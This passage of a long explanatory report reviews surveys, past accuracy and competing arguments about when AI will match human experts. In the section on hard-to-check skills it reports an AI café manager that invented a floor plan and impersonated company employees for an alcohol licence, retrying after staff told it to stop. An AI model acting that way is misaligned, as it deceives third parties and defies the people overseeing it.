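Panellists with different beliefs could all give an expected share of about 23% for the rapid scenario. One might be sure that 23% of her colleagues will choose it, which leaves no chance of a majority. Another might see a 23% chance that everyone chooses it and a 77% chance that nobody does. A third might see a 46% chance that just over half the panel chooses it, and otherwise expect nobody to.

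The AGI question doesn't have this problem, because its 80% is a real probability that more than half of the panel will agree. The panel may find it hard to reach a majority. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of its experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. It is much easier to check whether a problem has been solved than whether AI can outperform professionals in every occupation.

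### People who work on AI safety

The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security surveyed its attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to share their answers. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance by 2033. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. The 48 people who answered an optional question about the 25% date gave a median of 2030.

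These dates are closer together than those from the AI researchers, but the range from 2031 to 2036 only shows how much the respondents' 50% dates differed, not how sure each respondent was of the year. One person's uncertainty can be far wider: Lifland's 10% and 90% dates for the automated coder were almost six decades apart.

Readers of the results objected that the Summit mainly invites people who are already worried about AI. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has less reason to make a career of preventing its dangers, so few such people would attend. Another reader argued that most attendees came from one intellectual circle, which he guessed accounted for about 30% of the thinking on these risks. Agreement is weaker evidence among people who read and discuss the same arguments than among people who reached their views separately.

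The median is probably earlier than it would be among AI experts in general because of this selection. The selection doesn't show that the attendees are wrong, since people may also join the field because they studied the evidence and found it convincing. The survey is best used to learn what this influential group believes.

Much of the 17-year gap between the Summit's 2033 and the Institute's 2050 probably reflects disagreement about the pace of progress. The Summit counted physical jobs and set a stricter limit on cost, which should make its date later. The Institute's definition is stricter in other ways, because it covers every non-physical occupation and compares AI with the top tenth of professionals, but those requirements alone are unlikely to account for 17 years.

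### A small survey from October 2026

The news site Cybernews asked 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers when AGI would arrive. The survey ran online from 1 to 9 October, according to Playtech's Romanian report on the results, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for.

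About 22% of respondents said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. Another 4% thought it was impossible. The first two groups made up just under half of respondents, so the median answer was three to five years, or roughly 2029 to 2031.

With 103 people, chance alone could move these shares by eight to ten percentage points. The survey also asked people to choose a period, which doesn't show how unsure each of them was. It is still useful because it is recent, taken after the release of GPT-6 Astra. The 22% who said that AGI already existed were probably using a looser definition than the Institute's panel, since doing "a wide range" of tasks is much easier than doing 90% of the tasks in every occupation.

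### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast, and the combined forecast updates as people change their minds. It has two long-running questions that define AGI by a list of tests a single system must pass.

The easier question is about "weakly general" AI. To qualify, a system must pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and score at least 90% on a test of identifying what pronouns refer to. It must also match the 75th percentile of students on the math section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, and explore every room in the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

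The harder question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which the judges try to expose the machine. The system must also answer exam questions in many academic subjects, write programs that solve interview-level problems, and control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from instructions.

The median forecast for the harder question has moved much earlier since the question opened in 2020 and is now in the early 2030s. The median for the easier question is several years earlier. Neither date directly forecasts when AI will match experts. Current AI is far better at exams and programming than at physical assembly, so the model car could keep the harder question open even after AI has overtaken experts at most computer work. The easier question might resolve long before AI reaches that level, because a system can pass all four of that question's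 tests without being able to do anyone's job.

### Which human does each date refer to?

The last column of the table shows whether each forecast compares AI with an unaided expert, an expert using AI from a fixed date, or an expert using current AI.

| Source | Who answered, and when | Median | Human comparison in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, every task | 1,580 researchers, December 2024 | 2042 | Human workers; their use of AI is left open |
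| AI Impacts, every occupation | Same survey | 2098 | Human workers; their use of AI is left open |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Standing panel, April to May 2026 | 2050 if before 2100; about 2057 overall | 90th-percentile professional in 2025, so closest to an expert with 2025 AI |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Same survey | 2047 if before 2100; about 2054 overall | Same |
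| 2026 Summit on Existential Security | 59 attendees, February 2026 | 2033 | Human workers in 2025 roles; their use of AI is left open |
| Cybernews, reported by Playtech | 103 researchers, October 2026 | Three to five years away | Well-trained person; use of AI is left open |
| Metaculus, harder question | Site users, continuously updated | Early 2030s | No expert; fixed tests and human judges |

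In the definition of HLMI, "unaided" describes the machines, so it doesn't specify what tools the workers have. If workers could use the latest AI available and always knew when to defer to it, machines could be cheaper but never better, and HLMI would never arrive. Respondents who gave a date presumably didn't assume this, and most probably pictured people working much as they did at the time of the survey, without capable AI in 2016 and with chatbots in 2024. The standard may therefore have risen slightly between surveys, even though the wording stayed the same.

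The Summit's definition has the same gap. Its reference to the 2025 economy fixes which jobs count, but a respondent could read it as also fixing how people did those jobs, including the AI they used. The Institute's definition comes closest to closing the gap because it names 2025 performance. However, a footnote in the Institute's announcement describes the AGI question as about beating "top human performance" on most non-physical work tasks. That standard is higher than the 90th percentile and has no fixed year.

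None of these sources includes a question about when AI alone will beat experts who use current AI. Adding a few years to one of their medians won't give that date, because the delay depends on how long people keep improving the AI's work, which the surveys didn't cover.

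## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

Nobody can properly score forecasts of expert-level AI yet. Most of the dates are still in the future. Someone who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2025 also gave it a 50% chance of not arriving by then, so its absence is only mild evidence against their forecast. People usually judge probabilities by comparing many forecasts with what happened, but AI matching human experts for the first time is a single event.

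Researchers can instead check forecasts of benchmark scores, individual tasks, computing costs and company revenue. Forecasters predicted benchmark scores fairly well one year ahead. Over longer periods they often underestimated AI, while some company leaders predicted dates that were much too early.

### One year ahead

Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of that year in a survey by the AI Digest. Most were junior AI professionals, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with what happened.

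| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
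| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low and those made afterwards were about 10% too high, so the combined median fell between them, close to the actual result.

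Forecasters underestimated revenue the most. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure, which was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The three companies' total at the end of that year was closer to $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

Participants could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Their ranges contained it 70% to 87% of the time on the five benchmarks, but only 58% of the time on revenue. So their uncertainty was about right on most benchmarks, but they were overconfident about revenue.

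Participants also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its models' risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", but it did. Many had doubted that AI could give non-experts much help with such weapons.

### Three years ahead

In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They debated in teams and revised their answers, finishing in October, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

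Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports forecasts of when AGI will arrive, defined as when the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that it exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030 and a 20.5% chance by 2050. The median AI expert gave 9% and 46%, but only five AI experts answered.

Neither date has come, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Four of these questions were about AI's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On those four, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, an outcome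 superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

These are bad misses, but they shouldn't count as four separate ones, because unexpectedly fast progress in language models could have caused them all. The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines to capture at least 0.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So their low AI forecasts didn't come from a general habit of expecting slow technological progress.

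Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. This somewhat supports the trend-based methods described earlier, although the rule did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

The Institute's current panel may have the same problem with AI. In 2026, the Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

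### Dates for individual tasks

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers since 2016 about when AI will be able to do particular tasks. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the forecasts from the first two surveys with what AI could do by June 2023. For five of the 32 tasks, the table gives the date by which the researchers thought AI had a 50% chance of being able to do the task.

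| Task | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 | Status in June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | Done in 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert, when the facts are easy to look up | 2026 | 2027 | Done in 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | Done in 2023 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not done |
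| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | Mid-2021 | 2027 | Not done |

The 2016 dates looked good overall, with six too early and six too late. The 2022 dates looked much worse, because AI had already done nine of the tasks, all earlier than the researchers had forecast. The comparison is a little unfair because none of the 2022 dates could have proved too early by June 2023. The earliest that could happen was 2024.

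The probabilities are stronger evidence against the forecasts, because the researchers had given eight of the nine tasks less than a 10% chance of happening as early as they did. If all 32 tasks had really had a chance that low, we would expect at most about three to happen so early. AI had already done some of the tasks when the researchers answered. An AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and did five more of the tasks, which the respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

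Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years based on how hard a task sounds, regardless of when they are asked. The typical predicted date moved three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart. Someone who always answered "six years" would be right about a task that was six years away but badly wrong about one that was three months away. The researchers were also poor at predicting which tasks AI would do first. The correlation between the predicted and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match.

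Some of the more distant forecast dates already look far too late. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, researchers thought AI would take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions by August 2026, and formal proof checkers had verified the results. People still dispute whether AI could write such papers without help, but it seems unlikely to take until 2045 to learn how.

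In that post, Cotra reviews ten predictions she had made in January for the end of the year. She had given five easier tasks an 80% chance each and five harder ones a 20% chance each, which implies that about five would come true. By mid-August, she judged that AI had clearly done two, probably done a third, and done a fourth "in spirit". AI could play Pokémon at least as well as a ten-year-old and had solved the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, but it was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

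Cotra estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She warned that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI automating coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that these dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. It is therefore fair to treat the scenario's timing as a forecast, although no one expected every detail to come true.

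AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as predicted. It had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

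In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may be because it stopped counting older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Its largest error was expecting the public to care much more about AI than it did. The scenario also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened.

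The authors graded their own forecasts, and the results depended on their choice of method. They got 65% by averaging over categories of prediction, which is less flattering than the 75% they would have got by averaging over individual predictions. They chose categories because nearly half of the individual predictions were about computing power, which they thought gave that topic too much weight. Growth in METR's time horizon could also be graded in two ways, because the graph they originally published contained an error. The time horizon grew at 66% of the pace on that graph and 104% of the pace their model actually implied.

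The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. It said the most important part of the forecast was AI's speed-up of AI research, which Kokotajlo and Lifland had put at only 17% of the predicted pace. They replied that they had overestimated the speed-up at the start, so the 17% understated how much it had grown. For example, if they had expected the speed-up to rise from 1.5 to 1.8 times but it rose from 1.25 to 1.55, it would have grown by the full 0.3 they expected. Measuring from 1.5 would show a rise of only 0.05, or 17% of the expected growth.

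The reply is reasonable, but overestimating AI's current level still makes the forecast date for any given level too early. The grading also can't test the scenario's boldest claim, the sudden acceleration in 2027. As one reader of Second Thoughts commented, a good record on the ordinary years before the acceleration doesn't imply that it will follow.

In 2021, Kokotajlo had also written a scenario for the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it largely right. But AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy three years earlier than he expected, and the rise in AI-written propaganda that he predicted didn't happen. The praise comes from Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, and people are more likely to look back at a scenario that did well.

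### Company leaders' dates

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor judges Musk's forecast mostly false and Amodei's false in any meaningful sense.

Amodei's prediction seems to have been wrong mainly about timing, at least at his own company, where Claude now writes 80% of the code. That error still matters for planning, because a firm that had stopped hiring programmers in March 2025 would have done so much too early.

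Other forecasts will soon be tested. Musk said in 2025 that superintelligence would arrive by the end of 2026 "for sure". Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, said that by 2026 AI could probably do any job on a computer better, faster and more cheaply than a person. His forecast is hard to reconcile with the Remote Labor Index, on which the best AI tested by mid-2026 failed more than four-fifths of freelance projects.

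Taylor warns that her collection isn't a fair sample, because people who make striking predictions about next year tend to expect the most from AI. The collection shows that dates confidently predicted by well-informed insiders can be badly wrong, but not how often they are. She also includes a prediction of her own from 2023 that underestimated AI.

### Benchmarks and real-world effects

Forecasters have not always erred in the same direction, so we can't correct their dates by moving them all earlier or all later. The AI Digest's participants expected too much progress on SWE-bench and too little revenue. AI 2027 did too, though its revenue forecast was much closer. Both overestimated public concern, so even forecasts of real-world effects were wrong in different directions.

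Revenue depends on prices and adoption as well as on what AI can do. Epoch AI suggests that participants forecast real-world effects less accurately partly because they had less high-quality data to extrapolate from.

High revenue doesn't show that AI is close to replacing experts, because companies pay both for tools that help their staff and for tools that replace them. Second Thoughts argues that AI companies' revenue is extraordinary for such a young technology, but low if AI can do as much office work as the benchmarks imply. A forecaster could therefore underestimate revenue and still expect AI to match experts too soon.

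### From short forecasts to long ones

So far, people's short-term records haven't helped us decide whose long-term dates to trust. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later.

One reason is that people can agree about benchmarks but disagree about how closely they track progress towards human-level AI. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. This disagreement accounts for much of the difference between their forecast dates, and another year of accurate benchmark forecasts wouldn't settle it.

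Even the tournament's AGI question, which resolves in 2030, may not show much about which group forecast better. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by then, and AI experts gave 9%. If he hasn't, the result will only slightly favour the superforecasters, because both groups thought that outcome likely. If he has, it will be strong evidence for the experts' view.

We can also find problems in long-range forecasts before their dates arrive. After the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100. The chance can't fall when the period gets longer, so at least some of them hadn't thought the numbers through. Metaculus forecasts have also been unstable. Alexander notes that if its 2023 forecast for the easier AGI question was right, its forecast three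 years earlier was 25 years off.

Detailed models can fail because of a single input. Cotra's 2020 report was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become, according to a review by Alexander that a reader quotes under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. But she expected algorithms to improve much more slowly than they did, because she relied mainly on a study of an old image-recognition task on which researchers had already made the easy improvements. By Alexander's reckoning, that error, along with smaller ones in the same direction, made her forecast date much too late.

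Alexander argues that people misuse the record of past forecasts. Those who expect AI soon remember the forecasts that were too slow, while those who expect it late remember the hype, and both groups shift their dates in the direction they already favored. The errors are a better reason to widen the range of dates in both directions than to shift it in one.

Nearly all of these errors were also in forecasts of AI's progress on fixed tests or against people working without AI. None of these scored forecasts predicted when AI alone would beat experts using the same AI, so forecasters have no track record on that question.

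## Why do some informed people expect it to take decades?

Past forecasts don't show whose long-range dates to trust, so we have to look at the reasons behind those dates. People who expect a long wait mostly accept that AI has improved quickly on tests. They doubt that the improvement will extend to the rest of an expert's job, or that it can continue at this pace. Several are also forecasting something harder than beating an unaided expert, which makes the disagreement look larger than it is.

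### Learning on the job

Andrej Karpathy, a former AI researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, said in October 2025 that AI agents "just don't work". According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026), he thought they had no functioning memory and couldn't handle complex computer tasks reliably. He expected a "decade of agents" rather than a year of them. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, points out that by "agent" Karpathy meant an AI you would hire like an employee or intern.

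Karpathy soon changed his mind about coding agents. In November 2025 he did about 80% of his programming by hand, but by December agents did about 80% of it. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* (2026) reports that he credits better models that can stay on task for longer. He still thinks people should watch them "like a hawk", because they make wrong assumptions and build on them without checking, and they don't ask when they are confused. His ten-year estimate was for an AI that could work like a colleague, and these faults would be serious in a colleague.

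The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, explains the problem in more detail in a June 2025 essay (Patel, 2025). He says he spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast, with tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and he rated them 5 out of 10. His human editors got very good by noticing what worked and adjusting, but a model that picks up his taste during one session loses it by the next. He compares writing better instructions for a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student a longer set of notes.

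Patel gave AI even odds of doing a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and of learning any office job as easily as a person by 2032. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) argues that AI companies behave as if models' difficulty learning on the job will last. They pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, which would be pointless if models were about to learn these skills at work. This is weak evidence, because teaching a model Excel once could still be cheaper than having it learn separately for every customer.

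His example of a biologist is stronger. Part of her job is deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembles one. A company could train a model to do that, but other laboratories prepare their slides differently, and the biologist makes many other small judgements every day. Training a model for each laboratory and each judgement would cost more than it saved.

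In a reply to Patel, Greenblatt argues that the difference is one of degree. People learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and AI training can work the same way. Current AI is worse at judging its own work and needs more examples, but it is improving on both. He also thinks that other problems, such as getting confused, hold AI back on most useful tasks.

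The evidence since then mostly supports him on programming. Wiblin (2026) writes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that coding agents became useful in late 2025 without any visible progress on learning from experience.

An AI's forgetting matters for the comparison with an unaided expert only if the expert's experience of the particular job counts. Greenblatt's revised version of TED-AI excludes that experience, so an AI could qualify while still forgetting its work from one day to the next. Forgetting matters more for the comparison with experts who use AI, because an expert who remembers what the AI forgets may still have something to add.

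In his reply to Patel, Kokotajlo largely agreed with him about AI's near future. Both expected AI to be able to do taxes at about the same time. But Kokotajlo gave human-like learning even odds by the end of 2028, rather than Patel's 2032, because he expected AI to speed up the research needed to achieve it.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

In his debate with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular problem.

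Cotra replies that automating these jobs would be profitable, so companies will train AI on them while the engineers are still there. Cotra adds that a capable enough AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee questions whether automating the jobs would be profitable, because he expects the factories have already automated most routine work and need people mainly for repairs and unusual problems. Cotra answers that AI companies want more chips than the factories can make, so building more factories without having to find more experts would be very profitable.

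Lee's example overstates the difficulty, since real AI systems could spend years working alongside the engineers. But trial and error in a chip factory is slow and expensive, so Cotra's second reply works only if AI can learn from few attempts, an ability Patel thinks is missing.

Unlike most of the forecasts in earlier sections, Lee's is about when AI and robots could keep increasing their numbers without any people. His median is 50 years away, and he gives less than a 10% chance of it happening within 20 years. Much of his doubt is about robots' hands, durability and repair costs. He thinks AI could make all of a society's high-level decisions, with people wearing earpieces and following its instructions, at least a decade before robots could replace those people. His median is therefore weak evidence of when AI will match experts at cognitive tasks.

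Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, applies a similar argument to office jobs. He told Wiblin (2026) that a superintelligence trained in a data centre might be like a brilliant 21-year-old who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but not ready to run Apple. He guesses it would need six months to 20 years to reach a senior level, depending on the job.

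Copies of an AI could pool what they learn, so a thousand copies working for a year would gain a thousand years' worth of experience with routine cases. But they would observe only one year of the business cycle, and they couldn't learn from a crisis that hadn't happened yet.

Unwritten knowledge can make AI take longer to outperform an experienced expert at her own job, even if she works unaided. It can also keep her useful after that, for as long as she knows things that would improve the AI's work.

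### Skills that are expensive to check

Automatic rewards for correct answers have driven much of AI's recent progress. In Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord argues that these rewards suit mathematics and coding and almost nothing else. He says that an AI would need to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before such rewards taught it to make a profit.

The results from 2026 support this argument better than they support the others. Wiblin describes how Andon Labs put AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI hired two baristas, managed them over Slack, and arranged electricity and broadband. But it also made up a floor plan for an outdoor seating application and ordered 120 eggs, although the café couldn't cook them. It impersonated an Andon Labs employee to apply for an alcohol licence, and after staff told it to stop, it tried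 again under another employee's name.

The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The shop's fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Most new cafés fail too, so the losses alone don't show much. The shop's AI handled daily operations fairly well but gave almost no thought to long-term strategy, where automatic feedback is hardest to get.

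On AA-Briefcase, a test of month-long business projects that involve thousands of messy files, Claude Fable 5 completed everything required in only about 3% of tasks. Anthropic's data on research judgement are harder to interpret. When its researchers picked cases where they had gone in the wrong direction, Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better one 64% of the time, but it did so only 20% of the time in cases where they thought they had chosen well. Both figures rely on an AI's judgement of which direction was better.

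The best reply is that skills learned on easily checked work may carry over to other work. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Narayanan, Cotra gives the example of an AI that, after ten million practice runs on video games, might need only 10,000 real examples to learn to be a lawyer, instead of ten million. The same thousandfold reduction would turn Ord's 100,000 cafés into 100, which a large AI company could afford.

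Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of AI's gains carry over to messy work. METR found that AI improved about as fast on its messier tasks as on its cleaner ones, but none of those tasks was nearly as messy as running a shop. In 2026, Wiblin shifted his own forecast dates earlier by about a year, mainly because of useful coding agents, rising revenue and faster research at Anthropic. He considers AI's poor results on messy work the one important piece of evidence for later dates.

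AI takes longer to match unaided experts at tasks that depend on judgement, because the work is hard to check. The same difficulty keeps experts useful when they work with AI, since someone who can tell good work from bad can correct mistakes that automatic checks miss.

### Slower growth in computing power

AI companies have increased their computing power partly by spending more and partly by buying chips that would otherwise have gone into phones, computers and games consoles. Ord argues that neither can continue indefinitely. Wiblin expects AI to be using a huge fraction of the world's chip and memory production by 2030, while the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year.

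Suppose AI companies buy 20% of all suitable chips, production grows by 20% a year, and chips get 40% faster each year. To keep tripling the computing power they buy each year, the companies would have to multiply their share of production by about 1.8 annually. Within three years, they would be buying every suitable chip. After that, the computing power they buy could grow only about 1.7-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take 4.4 years instead of 2.1.

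Extra computing power also brings diminishing returns. Ord told 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much computing power. At that rate, ten times the computing power reduces the error by only about 11%. However, a small reduction in error can make a model much more useful, and Ord's figure doesn't include the benefit of better algorithms.

There was no sign of a slowdown by mid-2026. The world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI data cited by Wiblin. The price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by 50% since December 2025. That suggests demand is growing faster than supply, which gives investors a reason to pay for more chips but also means chips are already scarce.

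Wiblin has withdrawn much of a related argument. In January 2026, he thought that models were improving largely by thinking for longer, and that AI was on course to cost more than the people it replaced. Redwood Research then found that on METR's tasks, AI's cost had stayed at only about 3% of a person's, even as AI became able to do longer tasks.

A slowdown would affect both comparisons, because it would delay any ability that AI still lacks. Patel expects the yearly chance of AGI to fall sharply after 2030, when he thinks computing power can no longer grow so fast. Suppose the chance is 10% a year from 2027 through 2030 and 3% a year after that, for as long as AGI hasn't arrived. The median date is then late 2039, compared with mid-2033 if the chance stayed at 10%. Two people who agree about the chances through 2030 could therefore still give medians six years apart.

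Ord's own median is 2038, but that is for AI that is capable of taking over the world and doubles the pace of science and technology, a much higher standard than beating an expert at office work. His 80% range runs from about three years to more than a hundred, and he doesn't rule out nine months.

### The wrong kind of system

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence, however much training they get. He thinks they lack a good understanding of cause and effect, time and the physics of everyday objects, and that researchers need a different kind of system to provide it.

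Predictions based on such limits have done badly so far. In late 2025, many people in the industry thought AI agents would need a major design change before they could do significant jobs. Wiblin writes that coding agents then improved through more data, computing power and reinforcement learning, with no apparent progress on the supposed obstacles.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its language models had disproved a famous conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. The model used ordinary step-by-step reasoning and no mathematical software. It tried one approach after another until one worked. The successful approach used a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. A human mathematician had started on the same approach but given up because it was so complicated.

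This weakens the claim that language models can only repeat what people already know, but it doesn't refute a narrower version. Ord told Wiblin that AI still hadn't shown it could decide which mathematical questions were interesting or invent a new field, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. Wiblin adds that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much computing power it used on other problems before this success.

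If LeCun is right, today's approach may never match unaided experts at all cognitive tasks. But matching them wouldn't necessarily take decades, because researchers could find a better approach sooner. His claim is also getting harder to test, because companies now train language models on images and reward them for solving problems. If one of these systems matches experts, people may disagree about whether it is the kind of model he meant.

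### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. In his discussion with Cotra, Narayanan says he expects AI to transform the economy over decades, whatever happens inside AI companies.

Part of his argument is about what AI can do. He thinks AI often has to learn how to handle unusual cases by working in real organisations, which are reluctant to let it make expensive mistakes. This could delay the point at which AI matches unaided experts. He says AI tools that write research reports became useful before agents that shop for people because a bad report does less harm than a bad purchase. The rest of his argument is about adoption, and it could be true even if AI were already better than every expert.

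Narayanan also doubts that running a successful company is a fixed skill that AI could master. Success depends on having an advantage over competitors, and an AI gives no advantage if they all have it too. Cotra agrees that an AI starting a business would be competing against people who use AI. Both are comparing AI with experts who have current AI. Narayanan expects people's jobs to shift quickly towards whatever AI can't yet do, which would keep people useful. Someone could therefore expect AI to beat unaided experts by 2030 and still agree with him that people will be contributing decades later.

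Cotra thinks she and Narayanan are asking different questions. Narayanan wants to know when AI will have changed the whole economy, including cautious professions such as medicine and law, while Cotra wants to know where it will first have drastic effects. She worries that these effects will begin inside AI companies within a few years.

Patel shares some of the doubts about current AI but calls the slow-adoption explanation "cope". He argues that skilled immigrants find work quickly and that an equally capable AI would be even easier to hire. It could read a company's files in minutes, and the company could copy an AI that had already done well. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars, and Patel concluded in December 2025 that AI's revenue was tiny by comparison because AI was much less capable than they were.

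Patel predicted that AI would start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, but revenue has since grown faster than he expected. In July 2026, Wiblin said OpenAI and Anthropic were on course for annualised revenue of over $200 billion by the end of the year. By Patel's reasoning, this growth is evidence that AI has become much more capable. But that revenue would still be only about 1% of a $20 trillion wage bill, and Narayanan could explain the other 99% by slow adoption.

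### Tests that could separate the views by late 2028

The table lists results that would support earlier dates. The thresholds for AA-Briefcase, the shops and computing capacity are rough choices. The other rows use standards that forecasters or researchers have set.

| Test | Position so far | Result that would support earlier dates | Main argument tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small business's taxes | Patel gives even odds by 2028 | AI does a competent manager's week of work, from finding receipts to filing the form | Learning on the job |
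| An AI video editor | Patel gives even odds by 2032 | After six months, it understands the team's preferences as well as a person would | Learning on the job |
| Andon Labs' café and shop | Both losing money in mid-2026 | Both make a profit over a full year | Unwritten knowledge |
| Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending business that starts with $500 | About $10,000 in mid-2026 | Over $60,000, which its creators think a good human player could make | Skills that are expensive to check |
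| AA-Briefcase | About 3% of tasks fully completed | Over 50% | Skills that are expensive to check |
| World AI computing capacity | Doubling every seven months | Still doubling at least once a year | Slower growth in computing power |
| Kirgis and colleagues' test of open-ended research | Scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 | The original authors recommend acceptance | The wrong kind of system |
| A general personal assistant | Narayanan said in 2025 that one by 2026 would be a "big shift" | It sends emails and books flights reliably enough that he would use it | Slow adoption |

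The best models' final balance on Vending-Bench 2 rose about tenfold in a year, and at that rate it would pass $60,000 in another nine or ten months. But some newer models have done worse because their developers trained them to behave more ethically, so a low score may not mean low ability. If the scores on messy work have barely changed by late 2028 while AI has kept improving at programming, the case for later dates will be much stronger.

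The shops are more realistic, but their results are easier to misread, since one profitable year could come from a good location or luck. Andon Labs could learn more by opening several similar shops and assigning some to AI, some to human managers without AI, and some to human managers who use the same AI.

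## How should people plan when the date is uncertain?

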